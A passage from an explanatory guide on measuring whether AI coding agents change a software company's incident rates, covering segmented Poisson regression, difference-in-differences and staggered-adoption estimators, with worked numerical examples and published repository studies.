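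A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake an existing trend for an effect of AI adoption. Suppose the example company's risk per deployment had grown by about 1% of its value each week throughout the baseline year, from 1.5% to 2.6%, and continued at that pace after the agents arrived. The risk would average 2% in that year and 3% in the following half-year, as in case B, even though the agents had not affected it.

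The start date has to come from records of AI use, because testing a date picked by a change-point search would produce too many false shifts.

### The model

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial, set out the standard approach, called segmented regression. For incident counts with deployments as the exposure, the Poisson version is

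log(expected incidents) = log(deployments) + β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − T₀)X

where t is the number of weeks since the record began, T₀ is the week of adoption (here 52), and X is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. The logarithms are natural, so raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it into a multiplier.

- β₀ is the level: the logarithm of the risk per deployment when the record began. For the example company it is −3.91, and e^(−3.91) is 2%.
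- β₁ is the trend before adoption. The company's risk was flat, so β₁ is 0. A value of 0.01 would mean growth of about 1% a week.
- β₂ is the step at adoption. It is 0 in case A and 0.405 in case B, where the risk is immediately e^0.405 = 1.5 times as high.
- β₃ is the change in trend, which is 0 in both cases. If engineers gradually learned to catch the agents' mistakes and β₃ was −0.01, the excess risk in case B would shrink from 50% to about 16% after 26 weeks.

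The term log(deployments) is an offset, so the model doesn't estimate a coefficient for it. Including it makes the other terms describe incidents per deployment, and leaving it out changes the result completely.

| Estimated step at adoption | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| With deployments in the model | × 1.0 | × 1.5 |
| Without deployments | × 2.0 | × 3.0 |

Without the offset, case A looks like a doubling of the risk. If deployments had grown gradually, omitting the offset would have produced an apparent change in trend.

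Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected the last term of the equation in a *Corrigendum* to the tutorial, replacing t × X with (t − T₀) × X. With the original term, β₂ measures the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the record, a year before adoption. If the excess risk in case B shrank by 1% a week, the company would estimate a step of about 2.5 when the true step was 1.5.

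### A published case: Italy's smoking ban

The tutorial's worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. The data cover hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, in the 36 months before the ban and the 23 months from its start. The outcome is the monthly count of admissions, and the exposure is the population, adjusted for age.

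The model had a step and no change in trend, because earlier evidence suggested that the short-term effects of smoke on the heart disappear quickly. Admissions fell by about 11%, to 0.894 times the projected level (95% confidence interval 0.864 to 0.925). Adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate, to 0.885. Correcting the original model for overdispersion widened its interval to 0.839 to 0.953. The interval nearly doubled in width, which implies a variance about 3.5 times the Poisson figure, although Lopez Bernal and colleagues call the widening marginal.

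The effect remained clear because the hospitals had 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. The example company has 4 to 12 incidents a week, so the same correction could easily make a clear result uncertain.

### Step, ramp or transition

Before looking at the incident data, the analyst has to decide whether the expected effect of AI is a step change in the incident rate, a change in its trend, or both, and whether it would begin immediately. Choosing whichever shape fits the data best afterwards makes it more likely that chance variation will be mistaken for an effect.

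A step change is a suitable model when a company gives everyone an agent in the same week, while a change in trend is better when developers hand over work gradually. If the risk climbs steadily from 2% to 3% over 26 weeks, a model with only a level and a step will estimate a 25% rise, the average over the period, even though the risk is 50% higher by the end and may still be growing.

Many companies fall in between. At Honeycomb, AI use surged during February 2026, so that month belongs to neither the period before the surge nor the period after it. The analyst can leave the transition out, or treat it as its own segment and compare the periods on either side. Leaving it out also removes the weeks when engineers are still learning the tool, so the company should report the number of incidents in those weeks separately.

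### Seasons, clustering and correlated weeks

Suppose the company's risk per deployment is always 20% above average in the winter half of the year, when its systems are busiest, and 20% below in the summer half. If it adopts agents in October and looks at the next 26 weeks, it will see a rise of about 20% over the baseline year even if the agents have no effect. The offset doesn't correct for this, because it adjusts for the number of deployments, not for the risk of each one.

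One remedy is to add a sine and a cosine with a period of 52 weeks, which can trace a smooth yearly wave. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, which applies the same kind of Poisson model to drug safety reports, uses two such pairs to allow for a less regular pattern. The company needs at least two years of baseline data for this, because with one year the model can't reliably separate a seasonal rise from a trend.

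Overdispersion leaves the estimated step roughly the same but makes it less certain. The usual correction multiplies the standard errors by the square root of the dispersion, the ratio of actual to Poisson variance. Analysts can also use a negative binomial model, as *Volume and Structure of Maxillofacial Trauma Before, During, and After COVID-19 Restrictions* did for monthly facial injury counts, which had a dispersion of 1.76.

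Autocorrelation has a similar effect. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) reports a median correlation of 0.23 between successive points in 31 long public health series. If the company's weekly figures were as correlated as that, and the correlation faded steadily over longer gaps, the standard errors would need to be about a quarter larger.

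The Durbin–Watson test, a common test for autocorrelation, often misses it in short records. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) found that the test detected an autocorrelation of 0.2 in only 7% of simulated series of 48 points. A company that gets a clean result may therefore still need to account for autocorrelation.

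### How many weeks the analysis needs

The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the step in case B, where the true value is 1.5. It assumes a 52-week baseline, Poisson variation and counts that match their averages.

| Weeks since adoption | Level and step only | Trend added | Trend and change in trend added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 to 1.88 | 1.05 to 2.14 | 0.97 to 2.31 |
| 26 | 1.26 to 1.79 | 1.06 to 2.13 | 1.06 to 2.13 |
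| 52 | 1.28 to 1.75 | 1.13 to 1.99 | 1.09 to 2.06 |

Estimating the trend makes the step estimate less precise, because chance variation in the baseline data can tilt the fitted line, and the error grows the further the line is extended. With the trend included, the company has only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant step after 26 weeks. If the variance is twice the Poisson figure, the interval at 26 weeks runs from 0.92 to 2.46. Leaving the trend out gives a much more precise estimate, but it counts any drift that was already under way as an effect of AI.

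Adding older data to the baseline narrows the interval more than waiting for new data. In the model with a trend, a second baseline year would narrow the 26-week interval to between 1.17 and 1.93, while another 26 weeks after adoption would narrow it only to between 1.13 and 1.99. But the older data must still be relevant. If the company rebuilt its release process 18 months ago, the trend before that date is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI tools.

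*Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2019) reports how often a test of this kind detects a real change in simulated Poisson counts. When the combined change in level and trend was 0.5 on the log scale, the test detected it in 12% of series with 24 points and 52% of series with 48. These rates depend on the size of the counts, but a company with two years of monthly totals would probably miss moderate changes.

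### The same data, different answers

The choice of estimation method can also determine whether a change is statistically significant. Turner, Forbes and colleagues reanalysed a hospital's infection rate in the 10 months before and 24 months after it began cleaning rooms with dilute bleach. Six methods gave similar estimates of the immediate drop, between 0.37 and 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days. But the p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, so the drop was significant at the usual 5% threshold under only four of the six methods.

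It is fairly common for the choice of statistical method to change whether a result is significant. When Turner, Karahalios and colleagues applied six methods to each of 190 published series, two methods gave different answers about significance in 4% to 25% of the series, depending on the pair. None of the 200 studies that supplied these series reported a published protocol, so readers usually can't tell whether the researchers chose their method before or after seeing the results.

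For series of at least 12 points, Turner, Forbes and colleagues recommend restricted maximum likelihood, which underestimates autocorrelation less than the alternatives. Both studies used linear models, so this advice does not directly apply to small incident counts. But a company can still write down its main method in advance, run one or two others as a check, and report the size of the step with its interval instead of whether the step is statistically significant.

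### What else happened at the same time

Even a precisely estimated step shows only that something changed at about the time of adoption. In *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies of public health interventions* (2018), Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini regard other events that coincide with the intervention as the main threat to the method. Such events are common at software companies. Honeycomb, for example, reorganised a month before its use of AI surged.

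| Event | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs or a reorganisation | Engineers work on code they don't know, so each deployment is riskier | Teams with the same upheaval but no new AI tools |
| New monitoring | A larger share of failures enters the record | Hardware failures, which should also appear to rise |
| A release freeze | Waiting changes go out in larger batches | Leave out the freeze and the weeks after it, and use merged changes as the exposure |
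| Adoption prompted by trouble | Bad weeks just before adoption tilt the projected trend upwards | Refit the model without those weeks |
| A changed definition of an incident | The count moves without any change in failures | Reclassify old incidents, and compare hardware failures |

If a company adopts AI tools because incidents have risen, a real decline in reliability can be hidden. Suppose the company has 8 bad weeks at the end of its baseline, with 6 incidents a week instead of 4, by chance, and management buys AI agents in response. The fitted trend slopes upwards and projects an average of about 5.6 incidents per 200 deployments over the next 26 weeks. If the risk simply returns to normal, the agents will seem to have cut incidents by 29%. In case B, with 6 incidents per 200 deployments, the real 50% rise will look like a 7% rise.

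Leaving out the bad weeks removes this error if they were bad by chance. If they had a lasting cause, such as an overloaded database, leaving them out makes AI look worse than it is. The company should therefore report the results with and without those weeks and record why it adopted the tool.

### Comparison series

A comparison series is a measure that the other events should affect but AI should not. When researchers studied whether an Australian helmet law reduced cyclists' head injuries, they also tracked limb injuries. If the law had merely led people to cycle less, both kinds of injury would have fallen.

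Choosing the wrong comparison can be as bad as having none. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give the example of a part of England where councils dimmed streetlights or switched them off for longer from 2010. Researchers had feared that night-time road casualties would rise, but on minor roads they fell. Daytime casualties on the same kind of roads also fell, and the night-time series showed no additional effect, so the cause was probably something other than lighting. But when the analysts compared night-time casualties with those in a closely matched region, less lighting still appeared to reduce casualties. The other region had its own road layouts and data collection, so this comparison could not reveal local changes in either.

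For a software company, hardware failures are a useful comparison because AI-written code doesn't cause disks to fail. They go through the same monitoring and incident tracker as software failures, so they can reveal changes in recording, including a drop in the share of failures recorded. They can't help rule out developer layoffs as a cause, because layoffs affect code but not disks. The comparison may also be imperfect because Spotify found that industry-wide demand for AI had left less spare capacity to absorb regional failures.

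Hardware failures are also rare. Suppose the company has one a week, both before and after adoption. Without a trend in the model, the interval for the step in case B after 26 weeks is 1.26 to 1.79. Dividing the step by the change in hardware failures widens the interval to 0.91–2.48, because 78 hardware failures are too few to show that their rate stayed the same. A company with several comparison series, such as power cuts and outages at outside suppliers, may get a narrower interval by combining them.

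The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how the comparison enters the model. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, simulated an unrelated event that affected both series at the same time as an intervention. In the simplest scenario, an analysis without a comparison misjudged the effect by about half, however long the series. Adding the comparison as another explanatory variable was no better. Analysing the difference between the two series reduced the error to at most 3.5% of the effect. For counts, the natural equivalent is the ratio of the two series.

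The two series may also have been drifting apart before AI tools arrived. Manca and colleagues found that in noisy series of 24 points, a test of the earlier trends detected such drift only about a quarter of the time. They suggest letting the difference follow a flexible curve over time, though such curves are unreliable in short series. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend planning in advance to run the analysis both with and without the comparison series, and giving both results equal prominence. If only one of them shows an effect, the company should find out which series changed before it blames AI.

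### False start dates and pauses

To check whether the model finds effects where none can exist, the analyst can fit it to only the data from before adoption, using a false start date partway through that period. In the example where risk grows by 1% a week, a model without a trend would estimate a 32% rise at the middle of the baseline year, when the company had no agents. A result like that would show that the estimated step was actually drift.

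*Environmental Regulation and Chronic Conditions* applied this test to a Chinese policy on air pollution. With the start date moved 6 or 12 months earlier, the estimated effects were small and not statistically significant. *Understanding merger control remedies in China* backdated the event by a year, and the data still departed from the projection only at the true date. The example company could try every week from the 13th to the 40th and see how often the step at a false date is as large as the step at the true one. However, the test can't expose another event that coincided with adoption, because that event hadn't happened at the earlier dates either.

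Withdrawing the tool gives stronger evidence. If the risk rises when agents arrive, falls when the company pauses them and rises again when they return, any other cause would have to change at the same times to explain the pattern. In an eight-week pause with 200 deployments a week, the company would expect 32 incidents if the risk returned to 2% per deployment and 48 if it stayed at 3%, so the incident count would usually favour one rate over the other.

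The pause should follow a schedule set in advance, because a company that pauses its agents after an alarm does so when incidents are unusually frequent, and they would probably fall somewhat anyway. Code the agents have already written stays in the system, so faults that take weeks to appear will keep emerging during the pause.

### AI chats in open-source repositories

In *From Conversation to Contribution* (July 2026), Fang, Zhang and colleagues applied the design to public software projects. They searched GitHub for repositories where developers had saved their conversations with coding assistants such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. They used the date of the earliest saved chat as the date of adoption. Their main sample was 608 repositories whose first saved chat came after the repository appeared on GitHub. They repeated the analysis on 114 larger and older projects from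 that sample.

The monthly model has a trend before adoption, a step at adoption and a trend afterwards. It gives each repository its own level, adjusts for the repository's age and leaves out the month of adoption. The outcome is log(1 + Y), where Y is the measure under study, because many months had no activity and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

| Average per repository | Before | After |
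|---|---|---|
| Commits a month | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Bug-fix commits over the whole period | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Bug-fix share of commits | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Failure rate of automatic checks | 29.1% | 27.4% |

Fang and colleagues attribute the rise in the share of bug fixes mainly to the fall in total commits, since the number of bug fixes barely changed. In their time series model, bug-fix commits rose by 13.3% immediately after adoption and then declined, but neither change was statistically significant. The share of bug fixes and the results of automatic checks showed no reliable change either, and results were similar for the older projects. The study therefore found no broad decline in quality.

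It is weaker evidence that no deterioration happened. The model estimated an immediate rise of 3.63% in the bug-fix share, which may be larger than it sounds. If the researchers entered the share as a fraction, the estimate means a 3.63% rise in 1 + 0.096, which is about 4 percentage points and more than half of the raw increase. The transformation also shrinks changes in small counts because it adds one to each value, so a doubling from one bug fix a month to two registers as a 50% rise.

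The measure may have shifted. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, and coding assistants often write those messages. If an assistant labels its fixes more consistently than the developer did, the recorded share of fixes will rise even if the number of bugs doesn't. The first saved chat may also come long after a developer began using AI, which would make any sudden change harder to detect.

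Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are proxies and that other changes in a project could explain the results, so they make no causal claim. None of the measures counts incidents in live systems. About 90% of the repositories dated from 2025 or later, and most were small or had a single maintainer. Such projects have short baselines, and their activity often fades after an initial burst, whatever tools their developers use.

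*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared repositories that adopted coding agents with others that had not, and its results were less reassuring. Where the agent was the first AI tool, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because code can become more complex and trigger more warnings well before anyone has to fix a bug in it.

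## Comparing teams that adopted AI at different times

A company that adopts AI agents and a new database in the same month can separate their effects by comparing teams with and without agents. If every team uses the database but failures rise more among teams with agents, the database probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the example company gives agents to only half of its teams. Each half made 100 deployments a week in the baseline year. Over the next 26 weeks, the teams with agents make 200 a week, and the others continue at 100. The table shows each group's change failure rate, with incidents and deployments in brackets.

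| | Year before | Half-year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with agents | 2.0% (104 of 5,200) | 3.5% (182 of 5,200) | +1.5 points |
| Teams without agents | 2.0% (104 of 5,200) | 2.5% (65 of 2,600) | +0.5 points |
| Difference | | | +1.0 points |

The rate rose by 1.5 points in teams with agents and by 0.5 points in teams without them, so the estimated effect of the agents is 1.0 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison of the teams with agents would give an effect of 1.5 points.

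The comparison removes the change shared by both groups but makes the estimate less precise, because the second group adds its own chance variation. Assuming Poisson variation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 2.1 points for the simple before-and-after change and 0.0 to 2.0 points for the difference-in-differences.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without agents, the average failure rate in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different rates, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the estimate is biased if the adopters' systems would have become worse or better faster than the others even without agents. The method also assumes that teams don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the agents, and that one team's agents don't affect another team's failures.

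*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) points out that parallel trends can hold in percentage points or in ratios, but usually not in both. Suppose the failure rate rises from 4.0% to 5.0% in teams with agents and from 1.0% to 1.5% in teams without. In percentage points, the adopters' rate rose by 1.0 and the others' by 0.5, so the agents seem to have added 0.5 points. In ratios, the adopters' rate grew by 25% and the others' by 50%, so the agents seem to have cut failures by a sixth. Ratios make more sense if the shared cause multiplies every team's risk, as a busy season might, and points make more sense if it adds the same risk to each deployment. The choice matters much less if the groups start at similar rates, so it helps to find comparison teams that do.

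Analysts often check the assumption by testing whether the groups' rates moved together before adoption. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often miss real differences in trend. At the example company, if the adopters' rate had drifted up by 0.5 points relative to the other teams' rate between the two halves of the baseline year, a test would detect it only about 15% of the time. If that drift continued after adoption, it could account for half or more of the estimated effect.

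The company learns more by asking how large a violation would change the conclusion. If the gap between the groups changed by as much as 0.3 points during the baseline year, the company might allow for a further change of up to 0.3 points in either direction afterwards. The estimate then becomes a range of 0.7 to 1.3 points, before accounting for chance.

### Why the usual regression misleads

Companies rarely give agents to half their teams on one day and to nobody else. More often, teams start at different dates, which researchers call staggered adoption. The traditional analysis is a two-way fixed effects regression:

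failure rate of team i in quarter t = team effect + quarter effect + β × D

where D is 1 if the team has agents in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The team effect absorbs lasting differences between teams, the quarter effect absorbs changes that affect everyone, and β is supposed to be the effect of agents.

Suppose agents add 0.5 points to a team's failure rate in the first quarter of use and 2.0 points in the second, as developers delegate more work. A shared cause also adds 0.2 points to every team's rate from quarter 2.

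| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early teams (agents from quarter 2) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Late teams (agents from quarter 3) | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Agents raised a team's failure rate in every quarter the team used them, by 1.0 points on average. But the regression's estimate of β is −0.25, which would mean that agents lowered the failure rate.

The regression gets this result by averaging two comparisons. Between quarters 1 and 2, the early teams' rate rises by 0.7 points and the late teams' by 0.2, which gives a correct estimate of +0.5. Between quarters 2 and 3, the late teams start using agents while the early teams' D stays at 1, so the regression treats the early teams as an unchanged comparison group. The late teams' rate rises by 0.5 points and the early teams' by 1.5, which gives an estimate of −1.0 because the regression subtracts the growing harm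 to the early teams from the effect on the late ones.

Economists call comparisons with teams that have already adopted AI "forbidden comparisons". They don't bias the estimate if the effect is the same for every team and constant over time, but that assumption is hard to justify for AI tools.

Adding a third group of equal size that is still waiting for agents helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the waiting teams' rates are 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.2%, β becomes +0.5, which is still half the true average. The regression gives no weight to the early teams' 2.0-point effect in quarter 3.

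### The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid forbidden comparisons by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. For the example company, the method has five steps:

1. Group the teams by the quarter in which they adopted agents. Each group is a cohort.
2. For each cohort and each quarter from adoption onward, calculate how much the failure rate has changed since the cohort's last quarter without agents.
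3. Calculate the change over the same quarters for teams that still have no agents, and subtract it.
4. Average the resulting effects, with weights that the analyst chooses.
5. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of whole teams to obtain a confidence interval. Resampling whole teams preserves any correlation between one team's quarters.

In symbols, the effect in period t on the cohort that adopted in period g is

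ATT(g, t) = average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) in cohort g − average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) in teams without agents at t

where Y is the failure rate and ATT stands for average treatment effect on the treated. With the waiting teams included, the earlier example has three such effects.

| Cohort and quarter | Change in cohort | Comparison teams | Change in comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, quarter 2 | +0.7 | Late and waiting | +0.2 | 0.5 |
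| Early, quarter 3 | +2.2 | Waiting | +0.2 | 2.0 |
| Late, quarter 3 | +0.5 | Waiting | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Their average is 1.0 points, which is correct. The analyst can also average by time since adoption, which gives 0.5 points in the first quarter of use and 2.0 in the second. But only the early teams have reached a second quarter, so the increase could also reflect a difference between early and late teams.

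The comparison group can be teams that never adopt or all teams that have not adopted yet. The second option still works if every team eventually adopts, but the estimates stop when the last cohort starts. The method also assumes that teams keep using agents once they start, so a company that pauses its agents needs a different estimator. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) lists free software for the calculations: the csdid command for the statistics program Stata and the did package for R.

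An alternative is the imputation estimator of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. It fits team and quarter effects using only the quarters when teams had no agents, predicts what each adopter's rate would have been without them, and subtracts the prediction from the actual rate. Roth and colleagues explain that the main difference is the baseline. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure changes from the last period before adoption, whereas the imputation estimator uses an average of all periods before adoption. Averaging often makes the estimate more precise, but it requires parallel trends over a longer time.

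For incident data, using a single quarter as the baseline can also hide a real effect. Suppose a team's incident rate is normally 2% but rises to 3% for one quarter by chance, which prompts the team to adopt agents. If the agents then keep the rate at 3%, comparing it with the last quarter before adoption shows no effect. Comparing it with the average of the four quarters before adoption, three at 2% and one at 3%, shows an effect of 0.75 points, much closer to the true 1.0.

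Neither estimator can correct for groups whose outcomes were following different trends. Callaway and Sant'Anna demonstrated their method on US states that raised their minimum wage between 2001 and 2007, and estimated that the increases reduced teenage employment. But they rejected the assumption of parallel trends when they tested it, and still found evidence against it after adjusting for differences between places. They advise interpreting the estimates with care.

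### A simulated panel of 5,000 teams

Alenezi extended the simulation of software teams described earlier to check which estimator came closest to the true effect of adopting AI, which analysts can't learn from real data. The panel had 5,000 teams with different capabilities. About 70% of them adopted AI in week 16, 24 or 32 of the year, and the rest never did. Defect rates also drifted upwards and varied with the season in every team. Alenezi simulated each adopting team a second time with the same random numbers but no AI, and the difference between the two runs was the true effect.

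| Method | Estimated rise in change failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 points | |
| Before-and-after, adopters only | 4.53 points | 4.40 to 4.67 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 points | 3.65 to 3.95 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 points | 4.07 to 4.63 |

The before-and-after comparison overestimated the effect of AI because it included the general drift in defects. The regression underestimated the effect because it grew after adoption. Only the interval from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method contained the true effect, but it was about twice as wide as the others.

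The usual regression was wrong by only 8%, far less than in the three-quarter example. The error was probably small because the 1,510 teams that never adopted AI provided plenty of legitimate comparisons. The effect also stopped growing after about three months. The error could be much larger at a company where every team eventually adopted AI and the effect kept growing.

Alenezi then drew smaller panels to find out how many teams a study would need. The table shows the power of Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, or its chance of detecting a real effect, with a year of data.

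| Question | Number of teams | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Did deployment frequency rise? | 12 | At least 98% |
| Did the change failure rate rise? | 48 | 89% |
| Did it rise by different amounts in strong and weak teams? | 192 | 61% |
| The same question | 384 | 91% |

Comparing more capable teams with less capable ones requires many teams because the result is a difference between two estimates, each based on only some of the teams. In the simulation, the true effect was twice as large for less capable teams (5.6 points) as for more capable ones (2.8 points), yet a panel of 192 teams would still miss the difference about two times in five. A company with a dozen teams therefore has little chance of learning from its own data which kind of team handles AI better.

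These numbers are optimistic because the simulation had exact adoption dates and no errors in linking failures to deployments. The simulated effect of about 4 points is also large, and halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of teams needed to detect it. Most importantly, Alenezi assumed that the date of adoption was unrelated to a team's other characteristics, which is rarely true when teams choose when to adopt.

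### Studies of public repositories

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to public GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study identified 806 repositories that contained Cursor configuration files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. It matched these to 1,380 repositories without the files that had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months. The outcomes were monthly figures from January 2024 to August 2025.

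With the imputation estimator, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%. The increases lasted, while the gain in output faded after two months. But two other estimators, reported in an appendix, give conflicting results. The intervals in the table come from the published standard errors.

| Estimator | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | +30% (18% to 44%) | +42% (27% to 57%) |
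| Two-way fixed effects | +18% (9% to 29%) | +26% (15% to 38%) |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | −10% (−30% to 14%) | −4% (−23% to 20%) |

He and colleagues suggest that Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator lacked power because many monthly cohorts had fewer than 100 repositories. That explains its wide intervals, but probably not the whole disagreement, since those intervals don't overlap with the imputation estimator's. He and colleagues suggest the results may also differ because the estimators adjust differently for characteristics that change over time, such as the number of contributors. They prefer the imputation results, partly because these passed a test for differences in trend before adoption, but advise caution about all the findings on quality. The 30% and 42% figures are therefore much less secure than they appear in the study's abstract.

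Much of the increase may also come from there being more code. In another model that accounted for codebase growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. As with incidents, a higher total does not necessarily mean each piece of code got worse.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, published in January 2026, applied the imputation estimator to coding agents. It dated adoption from the first month an agent opened a pull request, and included only repositories with at least ten agent-opened pull requests. It analysed projects that had already used an AI code editor separately from those that had not.

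| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with agents | 401 | 117 |
| Matched repositories without agents | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The evidence is weaker for projects that used an AI editor before adopting agents. Their complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agents was already affecting it. The study reports several such differences before adoption, but no sustained earlier trend. Since it reports only the imputation estimator, readers can't tell whether its results would hold under the change of method that made such a large difference to the Cursor results.

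*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) reanalysed the same repositories to find out whether preparation helps. It compared projects that had committed any configuration for their AI tools, such as a file of coding rules for an agent to follow, with projects that had not. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 27% in those with configuration and 53% in those without. Warnings rose by 14% with configuration and 24% without.

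The gap is statistically weak, although it looks large. On the log scale, the two complexity estimates differ by about 1.3 standard errors and the two warning estimates by about 0.8. These figures are approximate because they treat the estimates as independent, even though they share a comparison group. Several hundred repositories may well be too few to answer this question, since Alenezi's simulation needed nearly 400 teams to answer a similar one.

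The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the files helped. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified the repositories at the end of the study, and only 3.8% of the configured projects in this comparison had committed their first file before the month they adopted agents. Projects with configuration also had far more GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and may have had stricter reviewers or better models. The paper presents its findings as hypotheses for further research. Writing a rules file still takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

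An increase in warnings or complexity doesn't necessarily mean more incidents. In a sample of warnings that He and colleagues examined, the largest increase after adoption was in violations of naming conventions, which rose from about 12 to 33 new warnings per repository each month. Logic errors, which are much more likely to cause a failure, rose from 7.6 to 9.7. Neither comparison adjusts for other changes. Complex code may well cause more incidents eventually, because engineers find it harder to change safely, but none of the three studies measured whether it did.

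Open-source repositories also differ from production services. Many are libraries or tools that other people install, so they have no live system to fail and no on-call engineer to record the failure. Companies may catch problems through mandatory reviews and staged releases that a volunteer project lacks, but each problem that gets through may do them more harm. These studies give a company reason to check its incident rates, but it can't use them to predict what those rates will be.

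### Problems with comparing teams inside a company

A company can apply the same methods to its actual incidents, but its teams are less separate than repositories on GitHub.

**Volunteers adopt first.** These teams may have better tests, newer systems and more spare time. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of constant advantages, but if volunteers were already improving faster than other teams, an analyst could mistake that improvement for an effect of the agents. Even a correct estimate for volunteers may not apply to everyone else. If less capable teams see twice the rise in failures, as in Alenezi's simulation, a successful pilot with the strongest teams will make a full rollout look safer than it is.

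**Practices and workloads spread.** Teams without agents may copy the stricter reviews that adopters introduce, which makes agents look worse. Agents can also look better than they are if teams share reviewers. Suppose agents raise adopters' risk per deployment from 2% to 3%, but the extra changes also overload reviewers and raise the other teams' risk to 2.3%. Comparing the two groups then shows a 30% rise instead of 50%.

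**Teams share services.** One team's faulty deployment may break a service that another team runs, and staff may record the incident under the wrong team. Suppose teams with agents make 2,600 deployments in a quarter and cause 78 incidents (3%), while the others make 1,300 and cause 26 (2%). If staff record 25% of each group's incidents under the other group, the totals become 65 (2.5%) for the teams with agents and 39 (3%) for the others, so agents appear to make deployments safer. The company should assign each incident to the team that made the triggering change.

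**Teams that never adopt AI are becoming rare.** *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* matched 117 repositories that had adopted agents after using an AI editor to only 73 that had used an editor but no agents. Repositories without visible AI files may also contain AI-written code, so He and colleagues describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with usual practice, which already included other AI tools. Inside a company, the last teams without agents may be those with the oldest or most safety-critical systems, and their failure rates may change very differently over time from those of adopters. Teams that adopt a few months later are usually a better comparison.

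### Randomising the order of the rollout

A company can avoid the bias that comes from letting teams volunteer by randomly choosing when each team receives agents. Few companies can train everyone at once, so some teams would have to wait anyway. Because the order is random, the early teams' failure rates would on average have followed the same path as the other teams' if none had received agents.

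Suppose the example company has 40 teams. Each makes 5 deployments a week without agents and 10 with them.

1. The company records a baseline year for every team, then sorts the teams into ten sets of four with similar size, services and failure rates.
2. Within each set, it draws lots for four start dates, one quarter apart. Ten teams start on each date.
3. It writes down the main outcome, incidents per deployment, and the method of analysis before the first team starts.
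4. In each of the first three quarters, it compares the teams that have agents with those still waiting, then combines the three comparisons.

If agents raise the risk per deployment from 2% to 3%, as in case B, the company can expect the following numbers. The last column is the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks, using all the data so far. The intervals assume Poisson variation, teams with similar underlying risks and counts equal to their expected values.

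| Quarter | Teams with agents | Their incidents | Teams waiting | Their incidents | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 39 | 30 | 39 | 0.96 to 2.34 |
| 2 | 20 | 78 | 20 | 26 | 1.10 to 2.05 |
| 3 | 30 | 117 | 10 | 13 | 1.14 to 1.98 |

After three quarters, the company has about an 82% chance of finding a statistically significant rise. The third quarter adds little because only ten teams are still waiting for agents, so a larger last group would help. The comparison ends in the fourth quarter, when every team has agents.

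If the teams' underlying risks differ widely, random assignment may still put several risky teams in the first group. Comparing each team with its own baseline year removes that imbalance, but it adds the baseline's chance variation and lowers the power to about 65%. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) addresses this kind of choice. When adoption dates are random and teams don't react before adopting, the usual regression and Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator are both unbiased, though each estimates a different weighted average of effects. The paper derives the most precise estimator in a class that includes both.

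Random adoption dates also allow a permutation test, in which the analyst randomly reassigns the dates within each set thousands of times and counts how often the recalculated result is at least as large as the actual one. The test doesn't assume that incidents follow a Poisson distribution.

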